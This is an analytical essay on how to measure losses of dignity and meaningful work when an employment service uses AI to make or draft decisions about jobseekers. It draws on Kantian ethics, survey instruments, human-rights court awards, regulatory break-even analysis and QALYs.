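A caseworker who mocks the way a jobseeker speaks wrongs them, even while approving the course they chose for their own reasons. The jobseeker has lost no autonomy, so an assessor who looked only for losses of autonomy would miss the wrong.

Loss of dignity is also the harm that people are least willing to see measured. A common objection to dignity scores is that human worth can't be expressed as a number, which is true for one sense of "dignity" but not for another.

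### Price, status and treatment

The contrast between price and dignity comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that a thing has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and has dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant gave skill and hard work a market price, and wit and imagination a "fancy price", but held that the capacity for morality gives people a worth beyond both. An employer can replace a skilled welder with an equally skilled one and lose nothing, but the welder as a person has no substitute.

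In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen draws on Kant to distinguish two dimensions of dignity. *Dignity as status* is the equal worth of every person. It depends on having the capacity for reason, not on using it, so wrongdoers and people with mental disabilities have it too. No state or employer can grant it or take it away. *Dignity as treatment* means being treated in a way that respects that worth, and it can be denied to different degrees. An official who keeps someone waiting for an hour without explanation denies them a little of it, while a guard who strips a prisoner for amusement denies the prisoner far more.

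For Ulgen, respectful treatment is mainly treatment that leaves people's autonomy and reasoning intact. An assessor who used this definition would count many losses of autonomy twice and would still overlook the mocking caseworker. A list by the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, apply to automated decisions, is easier to use. It has three kinds of violation:

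- **Humiliation:** making someone helpless or insignificant, or taking away their control over how others see them.
- **Instrumentalisation:** treating someone as exchangeable and merely as a means.
- **Rejection of one's gift:** making someone superfluous by refusing to acknowledge what they contribute or could become.

### The argument against measurement, premise by premise

Spelled out, the objection to measuring dignity needs five premises:

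1. Everyone has the same dignity, and nothing can reduce it.
2. Dignity has no equivalent, so no amount of anything else can make up for it.
3. A measure can only register something that varies.
4. Putting a number on a thing states what one could exchange it for.
5. This same dignity is what a harmful system damages.

If all five hold, a number for harm to dignity is either meaningless, because there is no variation to record, or insulting, because it puts a price on a person.

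| Premise | Dignity as status | Dignity as treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all, and nothing can reduce it | True by definition | False |
| Has no equivalent | True, if Kant is right | Disputed |
| A measure needs variation | True, and there is none | True, and there is plenty |
| A number states an exchange rate | False | False |
| A harmful system damages it | False | True |

The first half of the argument is right about dignity as status. Measuring status would give the same result for everyone, before and after any AI system was introduced. No system can lower anyone's status, so an assessor loses nothing by not measuring it. The argument also seems to rule out measuring how people are treated, but only because "dignity" means status in the first premise and treatment in the last.

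The fourth premise fails in both senses. A doctor can ask a patient to rate their pain from 0 to 10 without putting a price on it. Similarly, an assessor can judge a strip search worse than a curt letter without knowing how many curt letters would equal it.

It is harder to say whether any sum of money is equivalent to disrespectful treatment. People do accept money for insults, sometimes gladly. But an apology may repair harm that no payment could, and an official who offered jobseekers $50 for permission to insult them would insult them by making the offer. So it may be wrong to accept disrespectful treatment in exchange for savings, even if we can say how bad the treatment is. A later section covers how to compare losses that have no common scale.

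Even where measurement is possible in principle, somebody has to decide what to look for. German constitutional law has an "object formula", which forbids treating people as mere objects for others' purposes. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, found that nobody had worked out criteria for applying it to AI. Possible criteria include contempt, humiliation, manipulation and the absence of real consent. They consider choosing among these a value judgment that needs political as well as scientific debate, and they worry about who makes it when regulation relies on companies to assess themselves.

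### Asking people how others treat them

The most developed survey questions come from research on poverty. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a university research centre, designed modules on aspects of poverty that household surveys usually leave out. Diego Zavaleta Reyles proposed the module on shame and humiliation in *The Ability to Go About Without Shame* (2007). The title echoes Adam Smith's remark that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

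The module covers the stigma of poverty, how prone respondents are to shame, whether others treat them respectfully, unfairly or with prejudice, and how much humiliation they have experienced over their lives. The questions on humiliation draw on the Humiliation Inventory, a 32-item questionnaire that psychologists Linda Hartling and Tracy Luchetta published in 1999.

For assessing an AI system, questions about respectful treatment are more useful than questions about proneness to shame. Proneness to shame is a lasting trait that a new system would hardly change within a year, while answers about respectful treatment could change quickly, especially if the question concerns a single encounter. Workplace researchers already ask such questions. Jason Colquitt's 2001 scale of organisational justice has four items on how the person in charge of a procedure behaved, including whether that person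 treated the respondent with dignity.

All of these record feelings, which can mislead. In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defined humiliation as behaviour or conditions that give a person a *sound reason* to consider their self-respect injured. Someone treated with contempt for years may have such a reason but no longer feel humiliated, while a company director who has to queue like everybody else may feel humiliated without a sound reason. An assessor should therefore also record what happened, for instance whether the jobseeker could reply and whether the reply made any difference.

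### Human and algorithmic decision-makers

Several experiments have compared how people feel when a human or an AI makes decisions about them. In *Medical AI and Human Dignity* (2022), Paul Formosa and colleagues gave participants written healthcare scenarios in eight versions, which varied who decided (a human or an AI), whether the outcome was good or bad for the patient, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or an allocation of scarce resources.

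Participants generally felt better treated by humans than by AI, and better treated when the outcome was good. The decision-maker affected their sense of dignified treatment more than the outcome did for diagnoses, but less for decisions about scarce resources. Throughout, they saw AI as dehumanising and humans as the appropriate decision-makers.

*AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), by members of the same team led by Sarah Bankins, reports a similar experiment on six functions of human resource management. Participants again usually saw human decisions as more respectful, but on some measures they preferred a favourable decision by an AI to an unfavourable one by a human. A service that became more generous could therefore improve its dignity scores while treating people less respectfully, so the fair comparison for an assessor is between people who received the same outcome.

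Participants in these experiments imagined a decision, and in 2022 few had ever held a long conversation with an AI. More recent work uses real exchanges. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but that recipients felt less heard once they learned that an AI had written to them. Matan Rubin and colleagues also found an effect of this belief in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated AI-written responses as more empathic and supportive if they believed that a human had written them.

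The best evidence on job applicants is more favourable to AI. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants rated the interviews about equally, and 78 percent of those given a choice picked the AI. Because these applicants were seeking real jobs, the results should carry more weight than responses to imagined scenarios. However, human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment shows that many people don't mind being interviewed by AI, but not that they would accept having no human consider their answers.

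### What the Strasbourg court pays for

Some institutions have put a monetary value on such harms for decades. The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay someone whose rights it has violated. Part of the payment may be for *non-pecuniary damage*, meaning harm with no market price, such as distress, humiliation or prolonged uncertainty. The Court does not publish a scale of awards. It presumes, without requiring proof, that the violation caused such harm, and awards an amount it considers fair.

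Critics have called such awards unpredictable. Altwicker-Hámori, Altwicker and Peters tested this in *Measuring Violations of Human Rights* (2016) by analysing 929 awards, mainly from 2006, averaging €4,053. They used a regression to estimate how the size of an award varies with one factor while others are held constant. More than half of the awards were for failures of procedural justice, such as trials that took too long, so they used these as the baseline.

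| Interest violated | Awards | Compared with procedural justice |
|---|---|---|
| Life, physical and mental integrity | 24 | 105% higher |
| Private and family life | 26 | 51% higher |
| Procedural justice | 533 | Baseline |
| Property | 220 | No clear difference |
| Personal and political liberty | 31 | 37% lower |
| Physical liberty | 95 | 45% lower |

The percentages here are exact conversions of the published results. Altwicker-Hámori and colleagues report the first as 72 percent, using a common approximation for models that predict the logarithm of an amount. The exact ratio is e^0.72 = 2.05, an increase of 105 percent.

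According to the paper, the awards follow a pattern, and the two highest categories are the most closely connected with human dignity. That ranking is plausible, but it is based on only 50 awards, and the sample excludes deaths and disappearances.

The other factors in the regression suggest that the awards, though predictable, are a poor measure of dignity. Awards against older member states (other than Turkey) were 88 percent higher than awards against newer ones, partly because prices were higher in the older states. Companies and other legal persons received 52 percent more than human beings, although a company has no dignity in Kant's sense. Awards were 42 percent lower when the judges were not unanimous. Payments for unlawful detention may be low because many applicants were suspected of crimes, which has no bearing on their status. In one case the Court awarded a single euro because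 the applicant had asked for no more.

Altwicker-Hámori and colleagues defend the adjustment for prices on the grounds that money can't undo the harm but should at least provide some comfort, and how much comfort it provides depends on what it buys. This is a good reason to pay different amounts for the same wrong, and also a reason not to treat those amounts as measurements of it. *Non-Pecuniary Damages Before the European Court of Human Rights: Forget the Victim; It's All About the State* (Fikfak, 2020) compares 13 years of awards for killings, ill-treatment and arbitrary detention with the Court's professed aims.

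### Break-even analysis and the prison rape rule

US agencies have to show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs, even if some benefits are hard to measure. In *break-even analysis*, the agency works out how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and then asks whether a benefit of that size is believable.

In its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), the Department of Justice estimated that full compliance with its national standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities would cost $468.5 million a year. It also estimated that more than 209,400 people had suffered such abuse in 2008.

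It then put a value on each case prevented, using two methods for the most serious category of abuse of an adult. Studies of what society would pay to reduce such crimes gave about $310,000 per victim. Adding up medical costs, other losses and an amount for suffering, taken mostly from jury verdicts, gave about $480,000. The corresponding figure for young people was $675,000.

Prisons alone had 89,688 victims a year, and preventing 1 percent of the abuse there was worth $206.4 million. The standards would cost prisons $64.9 million, so they would break even if they prevented 64.9 / 206.4 = 0.31 percent of the abuse, or about 282 victims a year. Across all facilities, the break-even figure was 1,671 victims, less than 1 percent of the total. Other assumptions about values and prevalence raised it to at most 2,329. The Department of Justice never predicted how many victims the standards would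 save, but considered it reasonable to expect at least 1,671.

The department listed dignity and equality separately from these dollar values, among the benefits it could not express in money, and called both paramount. The rule broke even without them, so no one had to say how much weight they should get.

When the same department issued rules on accessible toilets in 2010, the unknown quantity was the value of the benefit, not the number of victims as in the prison rule. One requirement cost $32.6 million a year more than the benefits the department could monetise. The department expected people with disabilities to use the new toilets 677 million times a year, so the requirement would break even if they valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at 32.6 / 677 = $0.048, just under five cents a visit. Few people would dispute that avoiding humiliation is worth five cents. If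 the break-even value had been $500 a visit, the department would still have had to judge whether the benefit was worth that much.

### Compensation, willingness to pay and worth

In 2011 President Obama's Executive Order 13563 allowed agencies to consider human dignity when they weigh costs and benefits. In *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), Rachel Bayefsky argues that agencies should include dignity without putting a dollar value on it. They should instead explain concretely whose dignity is at stake and how a rule would affect it, an approach Bayefsky calls "qualitative specificity". Bayefsky still sees the appeal of a dollar value, because it would stop agencies from justifying an expensive rule by pointing to an abstract ideal.

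In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, the legal scholar Eric Posner praised Bayefsky's article but noted that the order implies an agency may issue a rule that fails a formal cost-benefit test if the rule promotes dignity. A careful description doesn't remove this difficulty, because a minister can learn from it what people will suffer but not whether preventing it is worth $10 million or $1 billion.

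Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that people are worse off when something they find morally abhorrent happens, and that the best way to measure this loss is to find out how much they would pay to prevent it. Posner and Sunstein accept that this loss isn't the main reason to protect moral values. That reservation matters a great deal for dignity, because what bystanders would pay to stop a humiliation depends on how much they care about the victims. The figure would be very low for a group that everyone despises, though its members have the same status as anyone else and probably suffer more disrespect.

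Around 2014, Cass Sunstein proposed a compromise in which agencies quantify what they can, acknowledge what they can't, and use break-even analysis to decide. This seems the best available approach when the break-even figure is very low or absurdly high, but someone still has to judge the cases in between.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing compensation, willingness to pay and worth. Compensation is what a court awards, or a victim would accept, for a harm. Willingness to pay is what people would give up to avoid the harm, which depends on their income as well as on how much they care. Worth is a person's status, not an amount. Like the value of a statistical life, a figure for a harm doesn't measure the worth of the person who suffers it.

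Compensation and willingness to pay can differ widely for the same harm, as they did in the prison assessment ($480,000 and $310,000). Choosing between them also involves a judgment about rights, which a survey can't settle. The service should ask jobseekers what they would accept to give up a human hearing if they are entitled to one, and what they would pay to get one if they aren't.

### Design A, where no human hears the jobseeker

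Under design A, in which the AI decides alone, every jobseeker keeps their status, but their treatment may get worse, and some of that can be measured.

Orwat and colleagues object that fully automated decisions usually take in no further information about a person's situation. Ulgen gives the example of a system that rejects an application for a health test because a detail is missing, where a human would judge whether the detail matters. The objection applies less to an AI built on a general-purpose model, which can ask about the missing detail and read the answer. To test whether such answers affect decisions, the service could prepare 500 pairs of files that are identical except that one file in each pair includes a relevant fact in the jobseeker's own words, such as a back injury that rules out care work. If the decisions differ in 400 pairs, the AI takes the added fact into account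 80 percent of the time. Caseworkers should take the same test for comparison.

The service could also ask jobseekers whether they were treated with respect, and compare the answers of those who received the same decision. It has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI, because feeling heard is poor evidence of respect if it depends on mistaking the AI for a person.

Break-even analysis calculates how large the harms must be to cancel out the savings. Design A saves $250 million a year in caseworkers' pay for one million jobseekers, or $250 each. Leaving aside the cost of the AI and the caseworkers' lost income, design A is worse than design C if its other harms amount to more than $250 per jobseeker. If the serious harm falls on 50,000 people, the threshold is $5,000 for each of them. Using the Strasbourg average of €4,053 to estimate that harm would be a mistake, because the average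 reflects other wrongs, other countries and the Court's own practices.

Even if the results on all these tests were good, people could still disagree about what counts as a hearing. On one view, a hearing means considering the facts and giving reasons, so an AI that did both well would provide one. On another, it requires a person who can understand what the decision means to the jobseeker and who is accountable for it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven make a related point about university advisers, whose job includes building trust with students and supporting them when they are anxious, as well as recommending courses. If the second view is right, design A denies people a hearing however satisfied they are, and the assessor needs a yes-or-no test instead of a score.

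Orwat and colleagues suggest setting such tests in advance. Their examples are decisions whose criteria nobody can explain to the people affected, and decisions about goods essential to a decent life. By that standard, the service could let the AI suggest vacancies on its own, but not let it stop the welder's benefits.

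## Meaningful work: what is lost besides wages

Design A would end the jobs of the employment service's 5,000 caseworkers, while design B would keep them employed but change their daily work. An assessor who counted only wages would record a large loss under design A and none under design B.

"Losing meaningful work" can mean several things:

- **Losing a job:** the caseworker loses colleagues, routine and standing as well as pay.
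- **Having a worse job:** the caseworker stays, but software now sets the pace, and there are fewer choices to make and fewer people to talk to.
- **Having a job whose point has gone:** pay, pace and colleagues are as good as before, but the AI decides so well that the caseworker's review changes nothing.

Employment records show who lost a job, and surveys of working conditions show whose job got worse among people still employed, but neither shows whether a job no longer serves a purpose. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes good jobs as those with fair compensation, worker autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity. By that description, a well-paid, respected official who could organise reviews in any order would have a good job even if the reviews were useless.

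### Felt meaning and good reason

Work is meaningful when people have good reason to find it worthwhile, which is different from feeling that it is. In the philosopher Susan Wolf's account, a meaningful life requires that people care about what they do and that it be worth caring about.

A worker might supervise an AI that sorts benefit claims, reading each claim, sometimes overruling the AI, and taking pride in protecting claimants. But suppose their corrections do as much harm as good, and no serious error would get through without them. The worker does find the job meaningful, but the reason they would give, that they protect claimants, is false.

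The supervisor believes that the work makes claimants safer, and an assessor can check that belief without judging anyone's tastes. If the supervisor simply enjoyed reading claims, it would be convincing to object that a happy worker has lost nothing and that it is arrogant to say otherwise. People can also do important work without finding it meaningful. A sewer worker, for example, may find the job tedious and never think about the cholera it prevents.

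To judge whether supervision serves a purpose, the assessor has to estimate what would happen if it stopped. Counting useful corrections isn't enough. A lifeguard who hasn't rescued anyone in ten years still has a reason to be there, because someone could drown tomorrow.

Even a job with no useful output can retain some meaning. In *Robots in the Workplace*, Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020) identify five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising skills, recognition and autonomy. A supervisor in such a job has lost the purpose but may still have the other four.

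### Three ways to measure it

Researchers mostly use questionnaires, labour surveys and estimates of the pay people would give up.

| Instrument | What people report | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Work and Meaning Inventory** | Agreement with ten statements about their work | A total score |
| **European Working Conditions Survey** | How often their work feels useful and well done; whether they can change the order, methods and speed of their tasks | Ratings from "never" to "always"; yes or no |
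| **Pay forgone** | The lowest salary they would accept for a meaningful job and for a meaningless one | Money |

In *Measuring Meaningful Work*, Steger, Dik and Duffy (2012) designed the inventory to measure a subjective experience. In a version headed *Work as Meaning Inventory* (2023), respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 10 to 70. Four statements concern positive meaning, such as having found a meaningful career. Three concern whether work helps people grow and make sense of themselves and the world, and three concern the greater good. It is unclear whether these three groups measure separate things. *Work Meaning in Self and World Perspective* tested a Polish translation on 403 employees, and their answers supported two groups instead, meaning for oneself and meaning for the world.

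The happy supervisor would strongly agree with the statement "I know my work makes a positive difference in the world," so the inventory can't distinguish a job that has a point from one that only seems to. The labour survey has the same limitation, since it records how often people have "the feeling of doing useful work". Its questions about the order, methods and speed of work are more factual, but they cover discretion over tasks, which is only a small part of governing one's own life.

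People say they would give up a lot of pay for meaning. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) cites a 2017 study by Hu and Hirsch in which people would accept $32,666 on average for a meaningful job but wanted $52,498 for a meaningless one. The jobs were hypothetical, and the difference may be smaller for real offers. The paper also cites a German experiment in which only people who already considered meaningful work very important would accept a lower wage for it. Such estimates depend on what workers believe about a job, so they can't show whether those beliefs are true.

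### Generative AI and motivation

In 2025, *Scientific Reports* published four experiments on generative AI and motivation by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues. According to the *Fortune* article *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), the experiments had 3,500 participants, whose tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both unaided. After using AI, people reported an 11 percent decline in intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, and a 20 percent increase in boredom.

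The harm appeared in the work that people still did themselves, so an employer who surveyed staff only about AI-assisted tasks would miss it. The experiments were too short to show whether the effect fades or accumulates over months.

Percentage changes also mean little on a scale without a true zero. Suppose that average motivation falls from 5.00 to 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, a drop of 11 percent. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, the averages would be 4.00 and 3.45, and the drop would be 14 percent. It is better to report the change in points, or to compare it with how much people's answers normally differ.

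Other results are more favourable. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs. Those with AI reported more positive feelings, such as excitement, and fewer negative ones, such as frustration. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because people can enjoy work more while using AI and then find it duller when they return to working without it.

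*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links collaboration with AI to moderately higher engagement at work, partly because employees found their work more meaningful and felt more confident in their creativity. This link is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, because people who already enjoy their work may be quicker to try new tools.

A panel study, which follows the same people for years, can partly address this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers*, Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) used German data from 2000 to 2020 and found no clear decline in job satisfaction, life satisfaction or mental health in occupations more exposed to AI, though self-reported exposure was associated with slightly lower satisfaction. These findings offer only mild reassurance about today's systems, because the data end before ChatGPT appeared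 and satisfaction isn't the same as meaning.

What people lose seems to depend largely on which part of the work they keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writers, found that several ways of dividing the work with AI saved time, but that a passive role in the early creative stage could reduce both satisfaction and quality. Initially stronger writers could suffer more from being left out. The research summarised in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* similarly suggests that employees find work more meaningful when they take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome.

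### Robots and the size of an effect

The largest study of meaning itself, by Nikolova and colleagues, concerns industrial robots. They combined data on robot numbers with survey answers from 26,083 workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries, collected in 2010, 2015 and 2021. Industries that adopt robots may differ in other ways that affect how work feels. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each industry's robot adoption from adoption in the same industry in other countries.

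They estimate that doubling robotisation reduces the meaningfulness of work by 0.9 percent and autonomy at work by 1 percent. Their meaningfulness index has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 (a measure of how widely answers differ), so a 0.9 percent fall from the average is about 0.45 points, less than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Nikolova and colleagues argue that the effect of robots on meaningfulness could still be large. In 2020 the food industry had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and the car industry had 629, about 750 percent more. They multiply 750 by 0.009 and conclude that catching up would reduce meaningfulness in the food industry by 6.8 percent. But their statistical model uses a nearly logarithmic scale, on which each doubling has roughly the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes just over three doublings, which at 0.9 percent each would reduce meaningfulness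 by less than 3 percent.

The loss of meaning was similar across tasks, skill levels, ages and genders, but repetitive work accounted for the loss of autonomy, and working with computers offset it completely. In the 2021 survey, robots seemed to increase autonomy, perhaps because workers had adapted or because that survey reached far more graduates. Nikolova and colleagues didn't know whether any respondent worked with a robot, and people who had lost their jobs weren't in the sample. A German study they cite found no effect of robots on satisfaction with work or life.

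An average can also hide opposite changes in the same workplace. Nikolova and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy that introduced a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists had more time to advise patients and found their work more interesting. Their assistants, who had known where every medicine belonged, now loaded the robot and put things where it directed. The technicians gained status because only they were allowed to repair it, even when the assistants knew how. A survey that averaged the three groups' answers might have found no change.

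### The materials laboratory study

In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company who had received an AI tool for inventing materials. The Decoder's article *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025) lists the claimed gains as 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations. According to a survey in later versions of the paper, the scientists were nevertheless unhappy with the tool. One supposedly felt that much of their education was now worthless.

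The study provided evidence that people concerned about meaningful work had lacked. It reported a loss that productivity figures would hide, in a large sample from a real workplace. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited the study.

Dugan and Lahart (2025), in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, describe how the study was discredited. In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had championed the work. Elkan wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. The economists took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research.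 Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan had thought large enough to run the experiment, denied doing so. Dugan and Lahart write that the student appears to have invented the whole study. The student told classmates that the data were real and only the agreement to use them was fake.

An assessor who saw the study cited by a newspaper, a central bank and a research service for Congress might have counted three sources, but none of the three had collected any data, so the study was the only source. Assessors should therefore count independent datasets instead of citations, and check whether anyone besides the author has seen the data. It also helps to redo the assessment without its most influential study. If the conclusion changes, the assessor should tell the people who will use the assessment.

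The disavowal doesn't show that scientists enjoy working with AI. It only removes one reason to think that they don't.

### The achievement gap

Philosophy can suggest what to look for when judging whether workers have good reason to find their work meaningful, which surveys can't settle. In 2021 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation opens "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve through work what they once could. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out their argument and replies to it.

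Danaher and Nyholm start from the idea that achievement is an important source of meaning. How much someone has achieved depends on the value of what they produce, how far they caused it, how much effort or commitment it took, and whether they acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. When an algorithm plans a warehouse worker's route, it takes over the part of the job that needs judgment, so the worker contributes less to the result and no longer has to work out how to get it. People who supervise machines keep more of the achievement than people who maintain them or follow their instructions.

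Scripter replies that this shows only that some achievements will disappear, not that there will be fewer overall. For the total to fall, automation would have to destroy more opportunities for achievement than it creates. AI could let more people achieve something ("achievement spread") or replace one kind of achievement with another ("achievement swaps"). For example, a caseworker who spends less time on forms might persuade a reluctant employer to hire someone with a criminal record. Scripter also doubts that warehouse picking ever offered much achievement. On this view, the problem with taking orders from an algorithm is the loss of autonomy.

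The reply rebuts a general prediction of decline, but it is less comforting for the people affected, because the pharmacist's gain doesn't make up for the assistant's loss. It also depends on people being better than AI at the new tasks, or at least still needed for them. If AI soon takes over those tasks too, each set of new tasks may last only a few years. An assessor can still ask what these particular workers will achieve under each design without predicting the whole economy.

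### The caseworkers under designs A and B

Under design A, almost no staff would be left to survey, so the service would have to follow the 5,000 former caseworkers after they left. Suppose that after two years 1,500 have no job, 2,000 have jobs they find less meaningful and 1,500 have jobs they find at least as meaningful. The average meaning score of the 3,500 with jobs would leave out the 1,500 without, who probably lost most.

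The service could give caseworkers under design B the inventory before the launch and a year later, and compare their scores with those of colleagues in offices that stayed on design C. If the average falls from 52 to 48 under B and from 52 to 51 under C, the AI probably accounts for about three of the four points lost under B. The service should also ask the labour survey's three questions about discretion. It should measure motivation in the work that caseworkers still do unaided, such as interviews, because Wu and colleagues found the harm in unaided work.

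The service would need a separate test to show whether the reviews improve decisions. It could take 1,000 decisions in which a caseworker changed the AI's draft and have experts compare the two versions without knowing who wrote which. If the experts preferred the caseworker's version in 420 cases and the AI's in 380, and saw no difference in 200, the net gain would be 40 better decisions per 1,000 changes. If caseworkers changed one draft in ten, they would make 100,000 changes a year for a million jobseekers. The net gain would then be 4,000 better decisions a year, less than one per caseworker.

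A caseworker who scored 65 on the inventory under those conditions would be much like the happy supervisor. But the experts should also judge how serious each error was, since preventing a few wrongful benefit cuts could justify many useless reviews. If jobseekers are entitled to a human hearing, providing one also gives the caseworker's job a purpose that this test doesn't measure.

A finance ministry might want the loss expressed in money. To estimate it, the service could let caseworkers choose between a post under design B and a lower-paid one under design C. If they would give up an average of $2,000 a year to work under C, the loss would be $10 million a year across all 5,000 caseworkers. Applying the gap in Hu and Hirsh's study to a $50,000 salary would give about $94 million a year. But that study compared meaningful jobs with meaningless ones, and design B may only make a job somewhat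 less meaningful.

The service could also test a version of design B in which caseworkers write the decision first and the AI then checks it for mistakes. This would take longer than approving drafts, but caseworkers would still do the early part of the work, and the study of writers found that a passive role at that stage did harm. The same expert comparison would show whether jobseekers got decisions at least as good.

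## Quality-adjusted life years as a model and a warning

Health services faced the finance ministry's problem decades ago. With a fixed budget, they may have to choose between a drug that keeps a few people alive and an operation that lets many people walk without pain. Health economists created the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to compare the two. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that is valued equally. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, uses QALYs to combine a treatment's effects on length and quality of life. An assessor could measure losses of autonomy and dignity in the same way if people can weigh them against years of life.

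### How economists build a QALY

Economists start with a standard description of health. The EQ-5D questionnaire, which NICE uses, has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Its newer version offers five answers to each question, so it distinguishes 3,125 (5⁵) states of health.

Each state then needs a weight on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to find it is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks a member of the public to compare living for ten years in severe pain and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If the shorter life is then seven years, the weight for severe pain is 7/10 = 0.7.

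Some people consider certain health states worse than death. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a version of the time trade-off that allows for this by adding healthy years before the bad state. Suppose a respondent finds ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state just as good as six healthy years alone. They would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state's weight is (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4.

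The *standard gamble* uses risk instead of time. The respondent chooses between staying in the state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. If they are indifferent when the treatment has an 85 percent chance of success, the weight is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The same person might give the same state a weight of 0.7 in a time trade-off and 0.85 in a gamble, because people who dislike risking their lives demand better odds.

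Both methods improve on ordinal ratings such as "slight" and "severe" because years and probabilities have equal steps. Researchers average the answers and use a statistical model to estimate weights for the health states that no respondent was asked to value.

A treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for four years adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 QALYs. Giving it to 50 such patients adds 40 QALYs, provided that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it.

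The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which researchers developed in the 1990s to compare the burden of diseases across countries, counts losses instead of gains. Its weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of the QALY scale. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.3 and dies 20 years before a standard life expectancy loses 10 × 0.3 + 20 = 23 DALYs. The more recent weights come mainly from describing two people and asking respondents which is healthier, so respondents don't have to trade away years of life. This question would be hard to adapt to dignity, because a humiliated person isn't necessarily less healthy.

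### The Oregon list

In 1990 Oregon published a draft list that ranked about 1,600 treatments by cost-effectiveness, to decide what its Medicaid programme for people on low incomes should cover. David Hadorn, a physician, reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991 that the list ranked capping a tooth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill.

Oregon had estimated that a tooth cap cost about $38 and improved a patient's quality of life by 0.08 for four years, or 0.32 QALYs. The surgery cost about $4,015 and improved quality of life by 0.71 for 48 years, or 34 QALYs. On these figures, each treatment cost just under $120 per QALY, and about 106 tooth caps did as much good as saving one woman's life.

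The state withdrew the list. Hadorn thought it had failed because people feel a duty to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, which cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't count. Others blamed crude data. Better estimates could have moved tooth caps down the list, but as long as a cap adds any benefit, some number of caps will still be valued the same as saving one life.

In a resolution against QALYs, NCIL, an American disability-rights organisation, notes that federal authorities found Oregon's plan incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The 1992 decision concerned a later version of the plan, which no longer ranked treatments by cost per QALY. The public had already rejected the adding up, but the government objected to the weights, because the state still relied on a telephone survey about quality of life in which people without disabilities helped decide how bad disabilities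 were.

### Disabled people and the value of added years

The philosopher John Harris had already objected to the weights in 1987. Suppose two people need the same life-saving treatment and each would live for another 20 years with it. One has a disability that gives those years a weight of 0.7, so treating that person yields 14 QALYs, while treating the other yields 20. Harris called this double jeopardy, because the misfortune of having a disability becomes a reason to deny that person treatment as well. He held that each person who wants to go on living has the same claim to be saved.

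Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that produced the most QALYs, because it would give them the best prospects. The reply is persuasive only if fairness means choosing what is best for an average person, and someone denied the treatment can reasonably ask for a better explanation.

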